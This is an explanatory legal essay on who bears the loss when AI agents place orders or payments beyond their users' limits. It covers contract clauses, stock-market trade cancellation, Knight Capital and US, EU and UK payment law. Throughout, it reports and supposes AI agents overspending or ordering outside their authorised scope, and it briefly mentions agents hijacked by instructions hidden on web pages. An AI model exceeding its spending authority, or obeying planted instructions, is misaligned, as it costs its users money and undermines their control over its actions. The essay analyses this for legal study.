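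Insurers can predict losses best when failures are independent, and failures of AI agents may not be. If agents running on the same model placed 10,000 server orders a day, each with a 0.002 probability of being out of scope, about 20 would be out of scope, and an insurer could plan for losses of around $760,000 a day. If a faulty update raised the probability to 0.2 and took a day to fix, there would be about 2,000 such orders and $76 million in losses. An insurer would probably cap what it pays for any single event, so when most sellers had losses at once, they would bear whatever exceeded the cap.

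## Contract terms and market rules that cancel out-of-scope acts

Without new legislation, a firm can limit what its AI agent commits it to by agreeing with its suppliers in advance that certain orders from the agent won't bind it. American stock markets already work a little like this, since their members accept rules that let an official cancel a trade made at an obviously mistaken price.

### Model terms for business contracts

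The most detailed attempt to draft such an agreement is a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer clauses that businesses can copy into their own contracts. They expect countries to take time to enact UNCITRAL's Model Law and want businesses to be able to get much the same result by contract in the meantime. The text is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, and the Institute's governing bodies have not approved it. The project runs until March 2027 and will also produce terms for consumer contracts, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. The European Commission is also planning model terms, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Experts to advise on AI-automated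 contract templates sought by EU Commission*, reported in April that the Commission was looking for experts to help.

The clauses are meant mainly for a framework agreement, which governs a series of later orders between two businesses. The firm with the $2,000 limit would naturally sign framework agreements with its three approved sellers, but its agent ordered $40,000 of servers from a fourth. The firm would therefore have no agreement with the seller where it most needs one.

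The drafters also consider an online marketplace that puts the clauses into the terms every user accepts. Suppose the firm and the fourth seller both trade on such a marketplace.

### What counts as unexpected

The draft's basic rule is that each party bears the legal effects of what its automated system does. The main exception is for an "unexpected outcome". The drafters found no common understanding of that phrase, so they offer three definitions and leave the parties to pick one.

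Under one definition, an action is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system. The server order is unexpected if the marketplace's terms record a $2,000 limit for the firm's agent, but not if they say only that agents may buy computer equipment, whatever the firm told its agent privately.

Another depends on what the parties could reasonably have expected, given the nature of the system and what the contract allows it to do. It resembles the optional article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law and has the same weakness, which is that it protects the firm less as AI agents become known for overspending.

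The parties can also define an unexpected outcome as any action that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract. Under this definition, the $2,000 figure in the agent's settings is enough, even if the seller never saw it. Because the wording includes objectives, it might also cover a business flight that an agent books within budget but for the wrong week. This definition is the most generous to the firm and the easiest to abuse, since a firm that regrets a purchase could edit its settings afterwards. A marketplace that adopted it would be wise to store the settings itself and record the time of every change.

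A companion clause requires each party to make its system's settings match the limits in the contract, and to warrant that it has done so. Suppose the contract caps orders at $2,000 but the firm forgets to enter that cap in its system. If the contract's limits define what is unexpected, the firm may still escape the $40,000 order, but it has broken its warranty and could owe the seller damages. If the firm's settings define it instead, the order broke no spending limit, and the firm probably has to pay.

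### An agent that isn't on the list

The parties can also agree which systems may trade under the contract, by listing them or by setting technical or functional requirements. Suppose the list names the firm's usual purchasing agent, but an employee tries out a different one and it orders the servers.

The draft offers three ways to handle a new, unlisted agent. The parties can leave the agent's actions outside the contract, and a court then applies agency law and the electronic contracting statutes. They can treat the use of an unlisted agent as a breach of contract, which gives the seller a claim but doesn't settle whether the order binds the firm. Or they can make the firm bear the legal effects of the order and compensate the seller for any losses, with an optional line that stops the firm from calling the order unexpected.

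Making the firm pay is the harshest of these and probably the most useful for safety, because it gives the firm a reason to control which agents its staff use. It could also penalize firms that were not careless. If the list names a particular version of an agent and the supplier replaces it overnight, the firm may end up using an unlisted system. Functional requirements would make this less likely.

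### The server order under four rules

Suppose the agent orders the servers on Monday, the seller ships them on Tuesday, and nobody at the firm reads the agent's log until Friday. The draft has four rules for what happens next if the order counts as unexpected.

| Rule | What the firm must do to escape the order | Result if the firm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release (option A) | Nothing | The order doesn't bind the firm |
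| Release by agreement (option B) | Object promptly and get the seller to agree | The firm owes $40,000 |
| Notice to reject or to accept (option C) | Promptly tell the seller that it rejects the order | Unclear |
| Notice or pay (option D) | Promptly tell the seller that it rejects the order | The firm owes $40,000 |

Only automatic release makes the order ineffective without anyone acting. The firm owes nothing on Friday, even though the seller shipped on Tuesday and had no warning. A seller under this rule can never be quite sure a sale is safe, because the firm's silence doesn't confirm the sale.

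Release by agreement gives the firm very little protection. The firm has to show that it could not reasonably have expected the order, and then both parties review what happened and may decide that the firm isn't bound. The drafters' comments make it fairly clear that the seller has to consent. A seller that has already shipped $40,000 of servers might agree in order to keep a good customer, but it doesn't have to.

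The rule that requires notice to reject or accept lets the firm keep the bargain if it wants the servers. Ratification has the same appeal, but the need for prompt notice under this rule gives the firm less time to watch the price of servers before deciding. The drafters don't explain what happens if the firm gives no notice. They state that consequence only for the notice-or-pay rule, which suggests that silence doesn't bind the firm under this rule, but a seller could argue otherwise.

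The notice-or-pay rule seems the best of the four. The firm has to read its agent's logs to protect itself, whereas the law of ratification rewards it for not reading them. The seller also learns within a reasonable time whether it has made a sale. The rule's weak point is that the draft doesn't define "promptly". The firm would say that it acted on the day it found out, and the seller would say that it waited four days. A fixed period, such as 24 hours from the order, would settle this and let a cautious seller hold the shipment until the period had passed.

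### Terms that bind only the people who agreed to them

None of these rules makes the order void in the full sense. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner acknowledge that a contract term can't determine whether a contract is legally valid, and that an agreed rule on attribution binds only the parties. If the firm's agent sells surplus computers to a dealer, who resells them to a school, these terms may release the firm from its bargain with the dealer, but they don't bind the school, which never agreed to them. Ordinary property law determines whether the school owns the computers.

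A marketplace can extend the terms to all its users, though. The firm and the fourth seller don't need to sign anything with each other, because each has agreed with the operator on how to treat orders that users' systems place with one another. Card networks hold banks and merchants to their rules on chargebacks (forced refunds) in much the same way. The operator could also show sellers each buyer's limit and hold the buyer's money until the deadline for giving notice, so the firm wouldn't have to chase a refund.

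The operator also chooses the rule, and an operator that earns a commission on completed sales has a reason to prefer release by agreement. If the buyers are consumers, the law on unfair contract terms limits what the operator can impose on them, which is partly why the drafters began with businesses.

Several AI companies, including OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon, have launched features that buy things for their users. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, suppliers of such agents manage their risk partly through contract terms, which can disclaim responsibility for purchases that users make from outside merchants. Such a disclaimer doesn't cancel the purchase. If one had applied when OpenAI's Operator bought the journalist Geoffrey Fowler his $31 eggs, he would have found it harder to recover his money from OpenAI, but the grocer's position wouldn't have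 changed, because the grocer isn't a party to those terms.

The Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that places all the responsibility on users if they find it grossly unfair. It also warns companies that they can't contract out of UETA's error rule, though that rule gives little help to someone whose own agent made the error. Suppliers rely heavily on confirmation prompts and caps on purchase size. The Forum cites the legal risk as one reason many shopping agents still don't operate entirely on their own.

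### How stock markets cancel mistaken trades

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has had a rule on "clearly erroneous" trades since 1990. It covers off-exchange trades in listed shares, and the exchanges have similar rules for their own trades.

Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an official compares a trade's price with a reference price, usually the price of the last sale before it. Outside normal trading hours, a trade is clearly erroneous if the difference is at least 20% for shares priced up to $25, 10% for shares from $25 to $50, and 6% for shares above $50. A share that last sold at $20 would have to sell for $24 or more, or $16 or less, for the trade to be clearly erroneous. If an event affects 20 or more securities within five minutes, the threshold is 30% whatever the share price.

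A senior FINRA official decides whether to cancel a trade, generally within 30 minutes of learning about it and no later than the start of trading the next day. The losing side can usually appeal, unless FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange. The exchange operator MIAX must receive a trader's completed form, *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023), within 30 minutes of the trade.

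The official declares a clearly erroneous trade "null and void", but the trade is valid until then. It is therefore voidable rather than void, and the person who can cancel it is not one of the parties. Cancelling at this stage causes fairly little disruption, because shares and money normally change hands only later, at settlement. In one special case, where several days of trading rest on the same false information about a security, the rule forbids cancelling a trade that has reached its settlement date. A company that sells servers and ships them the next morning has no comparable gap between sale and delivery.

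Officials can decide so quickly because they mostly need to know the trade's price and the going price, not what anyone's program was allowed to do. If an AI agent buys $40,000 of shares that its user never wanted, and pays the going price, the trade stands.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American securities regulator, gave a reason for this in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010). It called breaking a trade the "more extreme step", suitable only when the price is so far from the market that the parties should have been on notice of an error. The trades in *Quoine v B2C2* were priced so far from the market that they would have exceeded any of FINRA's thresholds, but the exchange had no right to reverse them.

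### The cancellations of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes that afternoon, then recovered almost as fast. Some shares fell much further. Bids for Accenture, a consulting company, went from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had met their duty to quote a price by entering "stub quotes" at absurd prices they never expected anyone to accept. When the real bids disappeared, automated sell orders reached the stub quotes.

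As the markets closed on May 6, 2010, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common standard, according to the SEC. They would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), reports 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. The shares involved were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled roughly one in 400 of the about 7.3 million trades made in those 20 minutes.

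A 60% threshold was unusually high. The regulators understood that exchanges typically chose 10% to 20% for an isolated error in one or a few securities. Someone who sold a $100 share for $41 did not get it back, although a sale at $40 was cancelled. The regulators' figures for exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) include about 8,000 trades at losses of between 20% and 60%, which were too small for the exchanges to cancel.

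Traders complained less about the figure than about how the exchanges chose it. The rules set minimum thresholds but let officials choose a higher one after the event, so nobody who traded during the crash could know which trades would be cancelled. The regulators' final report, as quoted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), found that this uncertainty can make firms less willing to trade. That is a serious problem because a shortage of willing buyers had let prices fall to a cent. In September 2010 the SEC approved new rules that fixed the thresholds in advance for most large events, including the 30% threshold for those that affect 20 or more securities.

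### Knight Capital

Those rules were soon tested by a much clearer case of software exceeding its instructions. Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new software on its order router in late July 2012, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but it would no longer stop once the order was complete, because Knight had since moved the counter that made it stop.

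On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending trades for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

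Almost all of the mistaken trades stood. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares jumped to $14.76 from the previous close of $3.50. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange* reported that the exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or above. A trade at $4.60 stood, although it was 31% above the previous close.

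Most of Knight's trades were nowhere near such extremes. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. In other stocks, its program mostly traded enormous quantities at fairly ordinary prices. Nobody had authorized those trades, but the people on the other side had no way to know that.

Knight asked the SEC for relief from some of the trades, without success. Its chief executive, Tom Joyce, said he respected the decision but complained that "by any definition this was an error" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). He was right, but the rules did not provide for cancelling every error. Within days Knight had to sell investors a large stake for $400 million. According to Knight Capital Group (2012), its losses would otherwise have threatened its ability to continue operating.

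### Why markets cancel so little

One reason is that the other party may have relied on the trade by making a second one. Suppose a fund was worth $50 before a crash. A trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 and sells them at $25 a few seconds later, for a profit of $10,000. If the exchange cancels trades more than 60% away from the earlier price, it cancels the purchase, which was 70% below, but not the sale, which was 50% below. The trader now has to deliver 1,000 shares it no longer owns. If the price has returned to $50, buying them costs $50,000, and the trader loses $25,000 because of somebody else's mistake.

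In 2010 four firms, including Knight, raised this danger with the SEC and proposed correcting the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. The trader above would then have kept its shares and paid more for them. A similar correction could work when an AI agent overpays for goods its user wants, but it wouldn't help a firm that never wanted servers at any price.

Certainty is another reason. After the Knight episode, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that clear rules on which trades could be broken had given the market certainty (quoted in CMS's *SEC*, 2012). Every trader would have learned from an exception for Knight that a large enough firm could get the rules changed afterwards. Schapiro later said that the SEC had no concrete plans to change the rules, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

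Cancelling Knight's trades would also have created moral hazard, where people take less care because others pay for their mistakes. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. If the trades had been void, the people who traded with Knight would have paid for these failures.

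The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. Having to honor its unauthorized trades cost Knight about 38 times as much. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make AI agents safer by voiding their unauthorized acts, because voiding Knight's trades would have removed the larger penalty. But Knight wrote and ran its own software. A shopper who rents an agent from an AI company can use only the controls the company offers, so leaving the loss with the shopper would improve the agent much less.

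The flash crash had no single culprit of this kind. Many people who sold shares for a cent had left ordinary automated orders in a market that briefly stopped working, so cancelling their trades did less to reward carelessness.

### Refusing bad prices in advance

Some firms told the SEC in 2010 that exchanges should prevent mistaken trades instead of cancelling them later. The crash offered some support for this view. The New York Stock Exchange, whose system slowed or paused trading when a share's price moved sharply, cancelled none of the roughly one million trades on its own market in those 20 minutes. The regulators thought the pauses probably explained this, although some people suspected that the pauses had pushed orders onto other exchanges and worsened the falls there.

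Since 2013, all American stock exchanges have used a mechanism called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around each share's recent price. By 2022 regulators trusted it enough to give up most cancellations during normal trading hours. FINRA (2022) argued that the bands could be considered better protection than cancellation because they prevent bad trades, and that traders would benefit from knowing that any trade within the bands will nearly always stand. The exchanges made matching changes to their own rules.

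FINRA kept cancellation for the cases that the bands miss. The bands don't operate outside normal trading hours, and they don't cover some securities, such as warrants. They can also be centred on the wrong price. In one of FINRA's examples, a company swaps every ten of its shares for one, so a share that closed at $5 should now be worth $50. Trading opens at $5 by mistake, and the system sets a band from $4.50 to $5.50. Trades within that band pass the check at about a tenth of the right price, and only an official who works out the $50 figure can cancel them.

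## Payment law: when an AI agent's payment counts as unauthorized

AI agents usually pay when they order, so a user who discovers an unwanted purchase has often already lost the money. Payment law determines when a bank or card company must refund the payment. It has its own tests of authority, and under most of them a limit known only to the user and the agent matters little.

Suppose a consumer asks an AI agent to buy a coffee machine for no more than $100 and gives it a card to pay with. A few days later the consumer finds that the agent has spent $900 on a machine built for cafés.

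### Two disputes over one purchase

The consumer has separate disputes with the shop and the bank. The shop's right to the price depends on whether the order bound the consumer, which is a question of agency law and the rules on electronic contracts. The bank's right to take the money from the account depends on whether the payment counts as authorized.

The consumer can win the dispute with the shop and lose the one with the bank, or the reverse. If the order wasn't binding but the payment was authorized, the bank can leave the $900 charge in place, and the consumer has to seek a refund from the shop. If the order was binding but the payment was unauthorized, the bank has to refund the consumer, who still owes the shop. Few people will sue over $900, so for most consumers the bank's decision determines who keeps the money.

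### Debit cards and bank transfers

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes Regulation E, which governs American consumers' debit card payments and most other electronic transfers from their accounts. Under its *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

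The agent had no actual authority to spend $900, and a consumer who promptly sends the machine back arguably gets no benefit. But the definition, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer furnished the "access device", meaning a card, code or other way into the account. This exclusion ends once the consumer notifies the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

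The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies the exception to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave, and makes the consumer "fully liable". If a consumer gives a nephew a debit card and a $100 budget and he spends $900, the consumer is therefore liable for the whole $900. In Hohfeld's terms, handing over the card gave the nephew the power to spend whatever was in the account, and the budget limited only his permission.

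A victim of theft does much better. If a thief had spent the $900, a consumer who reported the theft within two business days of learning of it would lose at most $50, and the bank would bear the rest. A consumer who reports later can lose up to $500. In the CFPB's example, a thief takes a card on Monday, and the consumer knows at once but waits until Friday to report it. If the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the consumer bears $50 of the $100 and $450 of the $600. There is no cap for transfers that happen more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the theft, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

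The difference makes some sense because the consumer chose the nephew and the bank knew nothing about his budget. If the bank had to refund the $900, relatives could also shop together and then seek a refund by claiming that one of them had overspent without permission.

Notifying the bank protects the consumer from then on. This is simpler than agency law, under which a firm may have to warn every seller that knows its agent. But the bank may be unable to tell the agent's payments from the consumer's, since both use the same card number, so it's safer to cancel the card as well.

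A consumer who disputes the payment may get the money back temporarily. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*, a bank that can't finish its investigation within 10 business days can generally take up to 45 calendar days if it credits the disputed amount in the meantime. The bank can take the $900 back if it concludes that the payment was authorized.

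### When the nephew is software

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. The official comment about family members and co-workers doesn't mention software. A court could therefore describe the agent's payment in several ways.

| Description of the payment | Who bears the $900 before the consumer notifies the bank | Who bears a later $900 payment |
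|---|---|---|
| The consumer made it, using software | Consumer | Consumer, probably |
| The company running the agent made it, with access the consumer supplied | Consumer | Bank, except up to $50 |
| The company running the agent made it, with access the consumer never supplied | Bank, except up to $50 | Bank, except up to $50 |
| No person made it | Consumer, on a literal reading | Consumer, on a literal reading |

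The consumer loses the original $900 unless the agent obtained the card details without permission. For example, an agent with access to someone's email might find a card number in an old receipt. Treating the agent as a mere tool is again worst for the user, because notifying the bank might then have no effect. A court would probably resist that conclusion, since consumers could then end their liability only by closing the account or cancelling the card.

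Payments by hijacked agents are harder to classify. Under the CFPB's comment, a transfer is unauthorized if someone obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and an agent reads them and sends him $900, he has deceived the software but never obtained the access device. The bank bears at least $850 if a court decides that he initiated the payment, but the consumer bears the full $900 if it decides that the agent or its user did.

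The consumer might have a better argument if the company that built the agent also supplied the means of payment. Regulation E defines "financial institution" to include anyone who issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers to the consumer. An AI company with its own wallet could qualify and would then have to investigate errors and pay refunds as a bank does. The CFPB's comment also relieves consumers of liability for erroneous transfers by a financial institution's employee. Software isn't an employee, but it would be odd if a bank could make customers liable for such errors just by replacing the employee with an AI agent.

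### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The shop's knowledge therefore matters more than under Regulation E. If the agent sent the shop a message showing a $100 spending limit, the shop could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority to spend $900.

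An American appeals court considered a similar problem in *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel to it for other flights. The fuel sellers couldn't tell which purchases were permitted, so the court held that he had apparent authority and the company had to pay. A shop that sells a $900 coffee machine to an AI agent with a working card and no visible limit is in much the same position as the fuel sellers.

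Regulation Z's official commentary weakens the argument that a payment is unauthorized if it exceeds a limit the shop could see. Like the comment on Regulation E, it makes a cardholder liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given, unless the cardholder has already notified the card issuer. The cardholder would have to persuade a court that this comment applies only when the shop had no reason to know of the limit. It isn't clear that a court would agree, or that it would treat software as a "person" who used the card.

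The cardholder's agreement with the issuer usually supports the same conclusion. Citibank's, for example, makes cardholders pay for transactions by authorized users and some other people.

A consumer who paid by credit card has other grounds for a dispute. Under Regulation Z, billing errors include charges for goods that the consumer "or the consumer's designated agent" did not accept. A consumer who refuses delivery could rely on this, though the issuer might reply that the AI agent was the designated agent, or that the consumer had no right to refuse goods that matched the order. After trying to settle with the shop, a cardholder can also raise against the issuer many of the defences they have against the shop. For these defences, the purchase generally has to exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. Courts have not settled how the location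 requirement applies to online sales.

If that defence is available, the consumer can argue that the $900 order wasn't binding and refuse to pay the card issuer for that reason. A debit card gives no equivalent right, because protection under Regulation E depends on whether the payment was authorized, not on whether the sale was valid.

The $100 budget could therefore save the consumer up to $850 on a credit card but nothing on a debit card. Few consumers are likely to consider this when choosing which card to give their agent.

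### Business wires

The $50 and $500 caps don't protect a business that pays by wire. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs those payments in the United States. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent has a login to the firm's bank and wires $40,000 to the fourth seller.

Under section 4A-202, a payment order is the firm's authorized order if the firm authorized it or is otherwise bound by it under agency law. If neither is true, the bank can still charge the firm if they had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The agent had the right login and code, so the payment would normally pass that procedure. The bank could then charge the firm the whole $40,000, even though nobody at the firm wanted the payment.

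Bank contracts rely heavily on such procedures. Citibank's wire terms treat any request that arrives with the right online credentials as "duly authorized", whoever is using the account. But a bank can't use a contract to avoid the statute's main conditions. If its procedure was commercially unreasonable, the bank generally has to refund an unauthorized wire with interest, unless the customer had rejected a better procedure and accepted the risk in writing.

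Section 4A-203 also lets the firm recover the money if it proves that no one it had entrusted with payments, and no one who got access through a source it controlled, caused the order, directly or indirectly. The drafters were thinking of outside hackers. Read literally, the section helps a firm whose agent acted alone, because an AI agent isn't a person, but a court would more likely decide that the employees who gave the agent its login had caused the payment indirectly.

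The firm's best protection is that a bank relying on a security procedure must also have complied with any written instruction from the firm restricting the payments it may accept. If the firm had told its bank in writing to refuse wires above $2,000, or to anyone except three named sellers, and the bank sent the $40,000 anyway, the bank would ordinarily have to refund it. This is the nearest American payment law comes to giving legal effect to a user's own limit, and it works because the firm has given the limit to the bank. The bank doesn't have to follow an instruction that conflicts with its written agreement with the firm, so the firm should get the bank to accept the restriction in advance.

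### Consent in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider, usually a bank. This looks better for a consumer who agreed to spend €100 and finds that the agent has spent €900. The bank would answer that the agreed form of consent was entering the card details and passing the bank's checks, whatever the consumer had privately told the agent.

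The directive requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove authorization. If the payment was unauthorized, the bank has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The consumer bears at most €50 of the loss, and the bank bears at least €850. But a consumer who was grossly negligent with passwords or codes bears the whole loss, and banks would probably argue that giving them to an AI agent was grossly negligent.

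EU law also makes it harder for the agent to pay unnoticed. For most online payments, the bank must use strong customer authentication, which requires two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The bank must also tie the approval to the exact amount and recipient. A consumer who gets a message about a €900 payment can refuse it, but if they approve it without reading the message, they have probably authorized the payment.

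Small payments of up to €30 and low-risk payments of up to €500 can be exempt from strong authentication, so a single €900 purchase is too large for either exemption. An agent that made nine €100 purchases might avoid authentication each time. But if the bank didn't require strong authentication, the consumer bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently.

The directive also allows refunds of some authorized payments. A customer can claim back a card payment within eight weeks if the shop initiated it, the customer's authorization didn't specify the amount, and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. A consumer who gave a shop standing permission to charge for whatever the agent orders might recover the entire €900 this way. If the agent accepted a displayed price, the shop would argue that the authorization did specify the amount.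 It is unsettled whether the agent's acceptance counts as authorization or only the consumer's original instruction does.

An AI company that starts payments directly from customers' bank accounts may need a licence as a payment initiation service. When such a service is responsible for an unauthorized payment, the consumer's bank refunds the consumer and then recovers the money from the service. The company that made the mistake therefore bears the loss without the consumer having to sue it, but only if the payment counts as unauthorized.

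A new Payment Services Regulation will replace many of these rules. The European Parliament and the EU's governments provisionally agreed to it on 27 November 2025, but it has a long transition period, so the directive still applies. Under the agreement, a payment that a fraudster starts or alters counts as unauthorized, and the provider must refund it. That would probably help a consumer whose agent a criminal had hijacked, but not one whose agent overspent at an honest shop.

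### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the directive's structure in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. A consumer ordinarily bears at most £35 of an unauthorized payment, so the bank would bear at least £865 of a £900 payment. The argument over consent is the same as under the directive.

British banks also reimburse many scam victims who authorized the payment themselves. Since October 2024, a scheme for domestic bank transfers has covered up to £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving banks normally split the cost. The scheme covers deception by fraudsters, so it doesn't help someone whose agent made an unwanted purchase from an honest shop.

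For credit cards, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 protects cardholders against use of the card by someone who isn't, and isn't legally treated as, their agent. But it lets the issuer charge a cardholder for losses caused by someone who got the card with the cardholder's consent. Section 75 makes the issuer share responsibility for a shop's breach of contract on many purchases over £100, but the shop in the example broke no contract because it supplied what the agent ordered.

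These are the likely losses if the user reports a payment promptly, the shop gives no refund, and no special refund right applies:

| Payment | If it counts as authorized | If it counts as unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card, $900 | Consumer: $900 | Consumer: up to $50; bank: at least $850 |
| US credit card, $900 | Consumer: $900 | Consumer: up to $50; issuer or shop: at least $850 |
| US business wire, $40,000 | Firm: $40,000 | Bank: $40,000, unless a valid security procedure shifts it back to the firm |
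| EU card payment, €900 | Consumer: €900 | Consumer: up to €50; bank or shop: at least €850 |
| UK debit card, £900 | Consumer: £900 | Consumer: up to £35; bank or shop: at least £865 |

### Why card payments can come back

A bank that refunds a card payment can often recover the money through a chargeback. It claims the amount from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can respond with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. Shops accept this because the networks require it of anyone who takes their cards. The shop's bank can deduct the money from the shop's later sales, so it rarely has to pursue the shop for it.

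The card networks allow chargebacks only on listed grounds, such as fraud, non-delivery, faulty goods or a wrong amount. The shop delivered a working coffee machine at the advertised price, so fraud is the only ground that might apply, and a consumer who gave the agent the card can't easily claim it. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

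If a fraud chargeback succeeds, the shop loses the $900 and may also lose the machine. The card networks generally shift this loss to the cardholder's bank if the bank authenticated the payment, for example with a code sent to the cardholder's phone. A shop that expects orders from AI agents therefore has good reason to require authentication, even though this makes using an agent less convenient.

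Wires and instant payments become final much sooner. A payment over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, is final once the Federal Reserve credits the recipient's bank. Instant payments become final within seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank usually needs the recipient's consent to return it. A seller can therefore ship goods at once, and its bank can let it withdraw the money without worrying about a reversal.

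The law can still shift the loss after an instant payment becomes final. A court can order the shop to repay, and Regulation E requires the bank to refund the consumer if the payment was unauthorized. But the bank has to use its own money for that refund. If a consumer's agent makes an unauthorized $900 card payment, the bank might recover at least $850 from the shop, but if the agent sends an instant payment, the bank probably recovers nothing. Banks therefore risk losing more from agents that can send instant payments than from agents that use cards.

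### How banks responded in 2026

Meta launched an AI personal assistant called Muse in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all announced in one week in October that outside AI agents couldn't move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Authorized services could still read customers' balances.

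Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorizes, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorize autonomous systems and who pays when something goes wrong.

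Besides safety, the banks have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, AI assistants could move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined profits.

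Other terms allow the agent access but hold the customer responsible for its mistakes. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may, from 24 November, treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes the agreement as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", even when someone has manipulated the agent. The customer has to revoke the agent's access, keep proof of the revocation, and notify the bank. Citibank's new terms also hold the customer responsible when an agent is hacked, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news article.

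The new terms extend to AI agents an older approach to human helpers. In May 2026, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already counted transactions by people with delegated access as the customer's own, "including those you did not want or intend". For an agent that overspends, the new terms may change little, because Regulation E probably leaves the consumer liable for the $900 anyway. They matter more for hijacked agents, where the law is less clear.

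Banks can't override consumer law by contract, though. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, doesn't let consumers waive their rights by agreement, and it requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. Wells Fargo's terms are "subject to applicable law". If a hijacked agent's payment counts as unauthorized under Regulation E, a consumer who reports it promptly is liable for no more than $50, regardless of the agreement. Business customers don't have this protection, and Wells Fargo's agreement expressly excludes them from its consumer liability rules. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining whether such terms were unfair. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers think the growing use of agents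 in financial transactions could test existing consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Who should bear the loss

The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs one of America's instant payment systems, held a panel on this problem at its annual conference in November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), the main difficulty is that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. An enforcement attorney from New York told the panel that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

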